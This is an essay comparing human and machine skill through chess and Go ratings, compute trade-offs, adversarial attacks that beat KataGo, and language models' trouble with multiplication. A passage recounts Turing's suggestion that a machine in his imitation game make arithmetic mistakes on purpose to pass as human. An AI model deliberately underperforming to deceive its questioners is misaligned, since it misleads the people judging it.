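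*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. At those rates, AlphaZero would examine 3.6 million positions in a minute and Stockfish 3.6 billion. DeepMind (2018), the company that built AlphaZero, says a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision. Stockfish therefore examined the most positions and the grandmaster by far the fewest, but AlphaZero was the strongest player of the three.

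AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did more than a thousandth as much computing, because its network did far more work on each position. It used four special-purpose processors that Stockfish couldn't use, while Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores. Silver and colleagues say some of the hardware they used isn't directly comparable. With 839 draws, AlphaZero took 57% of the points, a lead of only about 50 rating points. Strong chess players draw so often that the rating gaps between them look smaller than they might in a game without draws.

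The games in which the programs had unequal thinking time are more informative. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, says that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. So in this match, AlphaZero would have broken even with somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's time. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of games against Elmo, then one of the strongest programs, with a hundredth of the time.

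An exchange rate of this kind supports a common scale, at least within one game. If cutting a program's thinking time can cancel out its better judgement, then time and judgement both contribute to playing strength, and we can say how much of one is worth how much of the other. The rate isn't fixed, though. In earlier tests, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the value of extra time depends on how well a program chooses which moves to examine.

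### Thinking done in advance

AlphaZero also did much of its computation before the match. It played against itself for about nine hours using 5,000 processors, and its network stored some of what that search had found. A chess network can play reasonably well without search for the same reason. Researchers call this amortised planning, in which a system does the planning once, during training, and benefits at every later move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) studies it using chess as a case study.

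In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how well one kind of computing can replace the other. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex is convenient because larger boards make the game harder, and because an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so the rating scale has a known maximum. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards of different sizes.

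Using ten times as much computing in training could cut the computing needed during play to about a fifteenth. A hundredfold increase could thus cut it to about a 225th, so if the original player examined 225 positions per move, the new one could examine a single position and play about as well. This surprised Jones, who had expected the same amount of computing to help much more during play than in training. He suggests that search during play has to improve only one position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

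Timing two players at the board may measure the wrong thing. The player that answers instantly may have done more computing in total, just as a chess master who "sees" a move at once has spent years learning to see it.

Jones also found that a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. He compares this to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws against one wins two times out of three, and a player with ten against one wins ten times out of eleven. Each doubling is as useful as the last but requires twice as much computation.

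In Hex, playing strength rose smoothly with computation until play was perfect. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had learned a key insight. This evidence suggests that more computing can take a player from random moves to perfect ones without any visible change in kind, though Jones warns that this could be special to Hex, which has very simple rules.

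### Many attempts by a language model

Extra computing time can improve a language model's answers without any change to the model. The model can write out more working before it answers, or make many attempts and choose one. How much the answers improve also depends on factors other than time, and the gains eventually stop.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 500. If a computer can check the answers perfectly, speed turns this unreliable solver into a reliable one. More attempts don't help if the model's chance of success is zero, as a dog's is at algebra.

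Speed helps less when the check sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and about 999 wrong ones also pass. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. A machine that is a million times faster will produce accepted answers a million times sooner, but about 91% of them will still be wrong.

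When nobody can check a model's answers, one option is to run it many times on the same question and take the most common answer. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. But if it's right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so more computing makes the result worse. In practice, attempts by the same model often share the same mistake, and then a hundred attempts provide little more information than ten.

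Taking more steps can make an answer less reliable. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, a 100-step solution is right about 37% of the time and a 500-step solution less than 1% of the time. A model benefits from more steps only if it can notice mistakes and go back to fix them, or if the steps let it do something that it couldn't do in one go.

Extra time also helps more when someone can build on earlier attempts. That may be why the models in *ALE-Bench* did less well against people in the longer programming contests. People could use the extra hours to find a different approach, while the models may mostly have tried more variations. GPT-6 Astra likewise scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward more of its earlier work.

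### When speed raises the level

Faster computation can produce better answers only if the method's answers improve with more running time. Hutter mentions "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any moment with an answer and give a better one if they run longer. Chess search works this way, but multiplication doesn't, because a calculator is finished once it has the product. Some planning and search methods reach the best possible answer if they run long enough, but Hutter says that in more realistic problems, usually those that involve learning, many methods stop improving before they reach it.

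The calculator's speed can still be useful when someone else supplies the method. Splitting a 20-digit number into two factors by trying every possible divisor could take up to 10 billion divisions. That would take more than 300 years at one division a second, but less than three hours at a million a second. Every division makes progress, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, and no information is needed beyond the number itself. Under those conditions, a faster machine can solve problems that a slower one could not finish within a lifetime. For a 40-digit number, however, the same method would take the faster machine about three million years, so someone would need to find a better method.

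Many problems don't contain all the information needed to solve them. If a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, a doctor who thinks about them a million times longer still can't tell which disease it is, though the extra thought might suggest a blood test that would. Thinking faster wouldn't speed up the blood analysis. Similarly, if designing a drug takes a year of thought and testing it on patients takes five, a researcher who thinks a million times faster finishes the design in about half a minute and has the result after five years instead of six.

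## Chess and Go: how far above people a rating can measure

People and machines can play chess and Go directly against each other. This avoids a problem with tests of general ability, where a question written for people may not measure the same thing in a program. Every game has a clear result, and the results are used to calculate ratings, which have a unit. If any scale covers the human range and continues beyond it, a chess rating is the best candidate.

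In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played six games against Garry Kasparov in New York. Kasparov won the first, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and the other three were draws, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second.

People argued about what this meant before the match took place. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game in an earlier match with Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. A year later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same image in the same newspaper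 to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, was disappointed for another reason. Researchers had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics, but he complained in *Science* in 1997 that they had behaved like geneticists who spent their careers breeding flies for racing. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computation as a person to play at that level, which McCarthy took as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence.

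All three could accept that Deep Blue and Kasparov belonged on one scale of chess results, since they were arguing about how the machine got its results and what else it could do. Similarly, an aeroplane and a goose can be compared on altitude and speed, even though the goose can do things the aeroplane can't.

### What a difference in rating means

Chess ratings come from a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

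A's expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose a person rated 2,800 plays a machine whose true rating on the same scale is 3,600. The difference is 800 points, so the person's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101, or about 0.0099. That is about one point in a hundred games, which could be one win or two draws.

| Rating deficit | Expected score per game |
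|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.091 |
| 800 | 0.0099 |
| 1,200 | 0.0010 |

Each 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten. This makes Elo an interval scale in Stevens's sense. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 3,600 isn't "29% better" than one rated 2,800.

The formula also predicts that if A's odds of beating B are ten to one, and B's odds of beating C are the same, then A's odds of beating C are a hundred to one. Chess results fit this prediction well enough for the system to be useful, but the prediction doesn't have to hold.

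A short match gives only a rough estimate of a rating difference. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6 against Kasparov, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. If Kasparov had won the last game, the same calculation would have put him about 58 points ahead.

### Two pools that hardly meet

Magnus Carlsen was first on the December 2026 list of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) with a rating of 2,804, ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, both on 2,792, according to the Bulgarian news report *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (Sportal.bg, 2026). Chess programs are rated on separate lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the program Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, both for forms of chess in which the pieces start in a shuffled order.

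By the rating formula, Carlsen would score about one point in 1,670 games against Stockfish if its rating is 4,093, and about one in 366 if it is 3,829. Since this is the same program, at least one of these figures must be wrong for ordinary chess, and perhaps both are. The published margins of error are only 9 and 5 points, but they measure how well each rating fits the results of games against other programs. Carlsen played in none of those games, so the margins don't show how accurate the predictions about him are.

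News reports put the two kinds of rating side by side anyway. The Vietnamese report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress, 2025) gives the program Leela Chess Zero a rating above 3,600 and Carlsen 2,833. The 3,600 figure may be about right, but nobody has established it.

If two chess clubs never play each other, the secretary of one could add 500 points to every member's rating without changing the predictions for games within that club. Only games between the clubs could show whether the 500 points were justified. People and top programs are in nearly this position, because few people want to play a long series of serious games that they expect to lose.

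Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match in which grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela. That is one in eleven, which corresponds to a gap of 400 rating points. But the 4 points came from only one win and six draws, so the true gap could easily have been 300 or 600.

The wider the rating gap, the less a match reveals about its size. If a person is 800 points behind and scores only through draws, there is about a 13% chance that a 100-game match ends 100–0. If the person is 1,200 points behind, the chance is about 82%. A score of 100–0 is therefore compatible with both a large gap and a much larger one.

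One could instead build a ladder of programs. People would play a program weak enough to give them an even match, that program would play a slightly stronger one, and so on up to Stockfish, with the rating differences added together. DeepMind's Go programs have a ladder of this kind. A 2017 paper rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at 3,739. AlphaGo Zero beat that older version by 100 games to 0, a result too one-sided to measure the gap, so its rating depends on programs in between, one of which it beat by 89 games to 11. Small errors add up on a ladder. If each step is 50 points larger when measured against programs than against people, ten steps would exaggerate the total by 500.

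### Draws and the ceiling

Draws narrow the gaps on the programs' rating lists, as they narrowed AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. With a draw counted as half a win, as in the official rating, it scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Without the draws, it scored about 87%, and the same formula gives a lead of about 327 points. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things.

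Perfect play sets a limit that no program can pass. Nobody has solved chess, but Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) notes that most games between programs end in draws, as do most correspondence games in which the players can use computers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If it does, a program that draws nine out of ten games against a perfect player and loses the tenth scores 45%, which puts the perfect player only 35 points ahead. The program might therefore be close to perfect play in rating points even if the perfect player understood a great deal that it didn't.

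A perfect player in this sense wouldn't necessarily beat people often. A player that chose at random among all the moves that preserve a draw would never lose, but it would set few traps, and a careful master might draw with it repeatedly. Its rating among people could then be lower than that of a program that occasionally makes mistakes but exploits its opponents' mistakes.

### Judging the moves

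Another way to connect the pools is to rate players by the quality of their moves rather than by who won, as Regan and Haworth did in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). They had a chess program evaluate the possible moves in each position, then used a formula to predict how likely a player is to choose each move, given how much worse it is than the best one.

Regan and Haworth's formula has two numbers for each level of skill, called sensitivity and consistency. Suppose one move is best, another loses a tenth of a pawn, and a third loses the queen. A player with good sensitivity usually sees that the second move is slightly worse than the best, and one with good consistency almost never plays the third. Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to many tournament games between people with known Elo ratings. Anyone's moves, including those of players who died before Elo ratings existed, can then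 be compared with the typical moves of players rated 2,200, 2,500 or 2,700.

Rating players by their moves rather than their results makes much better use of the evidence. Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional might consider 50 games in a year a lot. At 40 moves per game, those 50 results come from 2,000 decisions. Rating the moves also removes the luck of facing an opponent who blunders.

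The method should also work on a machine's games, since the marking doesn't depend on who made the moves. But the marking program has to be much better than the player. Regan and Haworth wanted one so far ahead of the best people that it could serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. No program is that far ahead of Stockfish. If an older program marks Stockfish's moves, some of the supposed errors will be moves that the older program misjudged.

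Another problem is extending a formula beyond the people it came from. To use invented figures, suppose that players rated 2,000 lose an average of 0.12 pawns per move, players rated 2,400 lose 0.08, and players rated 2,800 lose 0.04. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 3,200, which would make that the highest possible rating. A curve that flattened out near the bottom might fit the human games almost as well and put perfect play at 4,000 or beyond. We can't tell from the human games which to use, because none of them is anywhere near that end of the graph.

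### A knight down

Strong chess players used to make games against weaker opponents interesting by giving odds, which meant starting without one of their own pieces. Grandmasters now receive odds from Leela, an open-source program that learned by AlphaZero's method. If a program playing without a knight scores 50% against a person, the missing knight has cancelled out its advantage, and the two are close enough for the results to be informative.

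The main results are below. The person's time is for the whole game, plus an extra amount for each move.

| Date | Opponent | Leela gave up | Person's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 out of 10 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9½ out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3½ out of 8 |
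| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8½ out of 9 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14 out of 16 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average near 2,170 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 out of 34 |

The first three rows are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and reports of the match it announced. Benjamin had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for the Deep Blue match. He won two games, lost one and drew five, with Leela taking a second or two per move. VnExpress attributes his two wins to blocked, symmetrical pawn positions, an old weakness of chess programs.

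*Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the games against Nakamura. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing versions of Leela, so he has an interest in their success, but he also records their defeats. Nakamura's 2 points out of 16 were a good result, because other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

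In the latest challenge, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program started without its queen and its opponents started without one knight. Any titled player who scored more than half the points in 30 consecutive games would win $300. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted time limits, and only Xiong, whose rating in fast chess is over 2,700, had a winning score.

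These results firmly establish that Leela is stronger than people at fast chess. If it wins easily without a knight, it would also win with both knights. The results don't yet show how much stronger it is, because the number of rating points a knight is worth depends on who is playing. Beginners lose pieces so often that one missing knight hardly matters. Between two perfect players, a missing knight would presumably decide every game, and no finite rating difference corresponds to winning every game.

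The human player's thinking time also matters a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games that Leela played without a rook. Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast games against top-50 players, but at 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The opponents were different, and many in Jerusalem were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings. Even so, the difference of nearly 600 points is larger than the rating gaps in most disputes about who is the best player in history. The report, which used Leela on home computers, estimates that in slow chess a fair opponent for Leela without a knight would have a rating of about 2,600. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, goes further and regards chess with one minute per player as a different game from normal chess, because mouse speed matters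 only in the one-minute game.

### When deeper search makes a player worse

Someone complained that Leela gave Benjamin a knight but used only a hundredth as much thinking time as he did. The reply, according to Kaufman (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, was that more time would have hurt Leela.

When the program starts a piece down, a deep search shows that every move loses against good play. The program then picks the move that would hold out longest against Stockfish, which is often dull. A shallower search doesn't rule out moves that a perfect opponent would refute but a grandmaster might not. In tests against programs trained to imitate grandmasters, Leela did best at knight odds with about 15,000 positions per move, and it used only 800 at queen odds. After a poor first day against Benjamin, the team raised the limit from 20,000 to 30,000 because a person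 with an hour to think sees more.

Blass objected that a correct search should estimate how likely the opponent is to make each reply and work out the result from that. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better search for these games. If Blass is right, depth was harmful only because the search assumed the wrong opponent, so the result isn't paradoxical. Still, finding the best move and finding the move most likely to beat a particular person are different skills, and a program can be better at one than the other. The change to a network trained for odds games shows how large the difference can be. Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Leela scored 30% against Navara before the change and 68% against Liang after it, a shift of about 277 rating points, though from rather few games.

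So the two attempts to compare people with programs measure different things. Regan and Haworth's method counts a dubious move as an error even if it sets a good trap for a grandmaster, but in an odds match such a move may be why the program wins.

A further result from Jerusalem raises some doubt about the Elo formula itself. A player's performance rating should be about the same whoever the opponents are, but Leela's was 2,321 overall and 2,417 against titled players. According to the Jerusalem report, Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is behind. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. The difference could be partly chance, since Leela played only 17 games against titled players, and about 100 points is small compared with the gaps in question.

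### Amateurs, KataGo and the ring

A far larger failure occurred in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board and remove any group of the opponent's stones that they surround. KataGo is an open-source program that learned largely by playing itself, and at its usual settings it is much stronger than any professional.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They had it practise against that copy and rewarded it for winning. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

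The adversary wins by building a small living group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of its stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. For a long time, KataGo could still save the ring, but its estimate of its winning chances stays high until it is too late. It then loses the whole ring and therefore the game.

The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. These results aren't transitive, so a single rating for each player can't represent them. A 97% win rate against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, and therefore far above every human player, including the amateurs who beat the adversary.

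Searching more positions doesn't remove the weakness, since the adversary can still beat KataGo when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player called Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the adversary's games and then beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against one of them.

KataGo's developers added positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this repair and two others: repeatedly training the program and new adversaries against each other, and replacing KataGo's type of network with another. Some repairs stopped the old attacks, but none stopped newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked again involved rings. One new adversary won 56% of games against a version of KataGo with the added training, even when KataGo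 examined 65,536 positions per move. That is well below the original rate, so the training made the trick harder to carry out.

A believer in one scale can reply that KataGo still beats professionals who play in the usual way, and that a rating was only meant to predict ordinary games. This is a fair defence of the rating as a summary. Wang and colleagues could also practise against an exact, unchanging copy of KataGo, which no opponent of a human champion can do. A champion such as Lee Sedol would have learned to protect his ring-shaped groups after losing one.

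But accepting that reply means giving up the idea that the rating measures how well KataGo understands Go. Checking whether a large group is in danger is among the first things a beginner learns, and a player rated thousands of points above beginners ought to have mastered it. The result favours separate scales, one for strength against ordinary opponents and one for resistance to opponents who search for weaknesses. It is also a better example than Deep Blue for those who see human and machine play as distinct feats, because KataGo differs from a person in the moves it plays and not only in how it chooses them.

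### Whether people can learn what the machines know

If machine skill were entirely foreign to people, they could lose to it but learn nothing from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero. *PNAS* published a version of the study in 2025.

They first looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's network that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. Each pattern is a candidate for a concept, as yet unnamed. They kept only patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that they could teach to a weaker network by showing it examples. Then they chose chess positions in which each concept mattered most.

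The grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have, but that people can learn it.

The study tested only four players, and solving one set of puzzles is practice for the next, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the concepts. The researchers also discarded every concept they couldn't teach to a network, so they could hardly discover that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. The study does establish that at least some of the difference between AlphaZero and a grandmaster consists of ideas that a grandmaster can pick up from examples. David Deutsch would expect this, and it counts against the view that the machine's skill has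 nothing in common with a person's.

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and strong programs soon became available to every professional. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody in the records had made in the same situation, and these new moves were better than those of earlier years.

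No experiment assigned some professionals to study with programs and others to study without them, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Using KataGo to score players who train with it or related programs is also a little circular. A player who had memorised the openings KataGo rates highly would score very well without understanding them any better, and a move that is new in tournament records may have come from a program the player used at home. Still, professionals can remember these moves and use them against opponents who are trying to disrupt their play, which a person couldn't do with random digits.

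The improvement hasn't made the contest close again. A grandmaster can learn why AlphaZero plays a certain quiet move and use the idea next week, but a game involves dozens of decisions, and the program needs only seconds to make nearly all of them well. Nakamura has prepared with chess programs throughout his career, but Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Leela beat him 9½ to 4½ in fast games that it started without a rook.

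## Arithmetic: what people, calculators and language models do

Nobody plays odds matches in arithmetic, because the gap between people and machines has long been obvious. It was already obvious in 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

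Turing remarks that "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic" would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine pretending to be a man would be exposed by its "deadly accuracy", so Turing suggests programming it to make mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low.

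Turing didn't want to judge people or machines by each other's strengths, so he wouldn't penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He took seriously the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the imitation game and still think, just as a man who can't pass for a calculator still thinks. He replied that the objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. People can still compare how fast the two add, but the result won't answer whether machines can think, which is the question the game was meant to replace.

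### Twenty-eight seconds and a nanosecond

On 18 June 1980, the Indian mental calculator Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers that the Computer Department of Imperial College London had picked at random. Guinness World Records gives her time as 28 seconds and her answer as

7,686,369,774,870 × 2,465,099,745,779 = 18,947,668,177,995,426,462,773,730

The product is correct, but some experts on calculating prodigies think the supervision must have been defective, because no other supervised performance comes close. That is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of cheating. Warne (2026), in *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?*, says Guinness still lists the feat as the fastest human computation. If the time is wrong, the best human time is probably longer, and the gap between people and machines is even wider than the record suggests.

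The school method for this problem requires 13 × 13 = 169 single-digit products and then the addition of 13 rows. Each number contains one zero, so 25 of the products are trivial, which leaves 144. Anyone who used this method in 28 seconds would have to do more than five products a second, even if the addition took no time.

A modern processor multiplies whole numbers of this size in about a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, if it runs at 4 billion steps a second and needs about four steps for the multiplication. A time of 28 seconds is about 28 billion times as long.

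This figure is a true ratio, in Stevens's sense, of two elapsed times for the same correct result, but it leaves out the time to enter the numbers and read the answer. Typing 26 digits at three a second takes about nine seconds, so a person with a computer would beat Devi's time by a factor of about three, not 28 billion. People can beat calculator users when typing is the slow part. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shakuntala Devi and other 'human calculators'* reports that Scott Flansburg set a record by adding a number to itself more times in 15 seconds than someone could with a calculator.

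The ratio also doesn't measure level, since Devi and the processor would both get every digit right. It does give Yudkowsky's picture of a short human range a unit, at least for this task, though that unit is time per product rather than intelligence. If an ordinary person needs ten minutes with pencil and paper, Devi was about 21 times as fast, or 1.3 factors of ten. The processor is faster than she was by more than ten factors of ten.

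### How to multiply without paper

Even Devi didn't know how she did it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). But there are known methods that suit mental work better than the school method, which produces rows of intermediate results that are hard to remember. One is to work out the answer a digit at a time, starting from the right. For 8,331 × 5,015, it goes like this:

| Column, from the right | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit of the answer | Carry |
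|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | (none) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer, read from the bottom up, is 41,779,965. The person has to hold only one running total in working memory, apart from the two numbers and the finished digits.

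Memorising more facts reduces the work further. Someone who knows every product up to 99 × 99 can treat each pair of digits as one unit, a technique that psychologists call chunking. A 13-digit number then has seven units instead of 13, and Devi's problem needs 49 products instead of 169. This requires memorising 5,050 different products, compared with 55 for single digits. Doing 49 such products in 28 seconds would still be astonishing, but it is fewer than two a second.

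The length of a number can make a feat look harder than it is. In 1977 Devi found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds, while a Univac computer took 62, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shakuntala Devi*. If the root is a whole number, it must lie between about 496 million and 548 million, because 23rd powers of smaller or larger numbers have the wrong number of digits. The last digit of the long number also determines the last digit of the root. If the long number ends in 7, for example, the root ends in 3. Finding the digits in between is still very hard, but there are far fewer of them than the 201 on the blackboard.

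### Same answer, different procedure

A processor works in binary, where Devi's numbers have 43 and 42 digits, each a 0 or a 1. Its circuits form all 1,806 products of two binary digits at the same time, then add them up in layers. The product of two binary digits is 1 if both are 1 and otherwise 0, so the processor doesn't need a multiplication table. An expert works through far fewer but harder products, one after another. The processor and the expert follow different procedures but compute the same function, meaning that they give the same product for any two numbers within their range.

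Bridgman would allow one word, "multiplication", for both procedures as long as their results agree. The results stop agreeing when the numbers get too long for one of the procedures. A person loses track. A processor typically keeps whole numbers in units of 64 binary digits, and Devi's product doesn't fit into one, so a carelessly written program would keep only the last 64 and print 2,768,964,291,972,641,250. A person who knows some arithmetic would see that this is wrong, because the product of two 13-digit numbers has at least 25 digits and this has 19.

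Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine behave differently from its design, from "errors of conclusion", which can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output. The processor in this example works as designed, and its output is wrong only when read as the product, so this is an error of conclusion.

Neither a multiplying circuit nor the column method includes any knowledge of when to multiply. Devi certainly had that knowledge, but her 28-second multiplication didn't test it.

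When Turing was writing, "computer" could still mean a person employed to calculate, for example to produce astronomical or ballistic tables. He explains digital computers by comparing them with these people, who follow a book of rules and have "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Machines could take over this work because employers already had other people choose the problems and write the rules. The machines didn't need to be very fast, either. Turing thought that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have been definitely faster than a human computer, though about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine of Turing's day.

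### Language models and long multiplication

Language models can be bad at multiplication, even though they run on chips that multiply as fast as any others. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT got only 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 59%. With longer numbers, accuracy fell towards zero. Turing suggested that a machine playing his imitation game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as human, which these models wouldn't have needed to do.

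Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved nearly all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working. People also make more mistakes as numbers get longer, but someone who has learned long multiplication with three-digit numbers can usually extend it to five digits by working patiently on paper.

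Even the wrong answers were often partly right, because some digits of a product are easy to get without multiplying in full. For 4,738 × 6,219, the last digit must be 2, because 8 × 9 = 72. The first two digits must be close to 29, because 4.7 × 6.2 is about 29. Dziri and colleagues found that the models had learned shortcuts of this kind.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train the same small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. The standard method showed the network only problems and answers. The other method also showed it the working at first, then removed a little more of the working in each round until only the answer was left. The network trained with the standard method got less than 1% of the products right, and the other got 100%. A much larger network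 trained with the standard method did no better than the small one trained the same way.

The network that failed still got about 81% of the individual digits right. Its mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the answer. If they had fallen at random, about 18% of its eight-digit answers would have been completely correct. The network quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the third from the right, but never the four in between, which are columns 4 to 7 in the table above. The digit in column 4 depends on four products and on a carry affected by every column to its right.

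Training improves a network through many small adjustments, and according to Bai and colleagues the standard method got stuck at a point where no small adjustment led to correct middle digits. In the successful network, the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products, and the second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers then trained another network without any written working, but had it also predict the running totals (the "total with carry" column of the table), and it got 99% of the multiplications right.

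Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes Bai and colleagues' explanation that multiplication is hard for transformers because each digit depends on others far away in the sequence. Wei argues that the distance comes from writing the problem on one line. On a grid, as on squared paper, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring squares. Wei trained a network with 321 adjustable numbers to apply one step of the procedure repeatedly. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it solved every test problem, including those with numbers of 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

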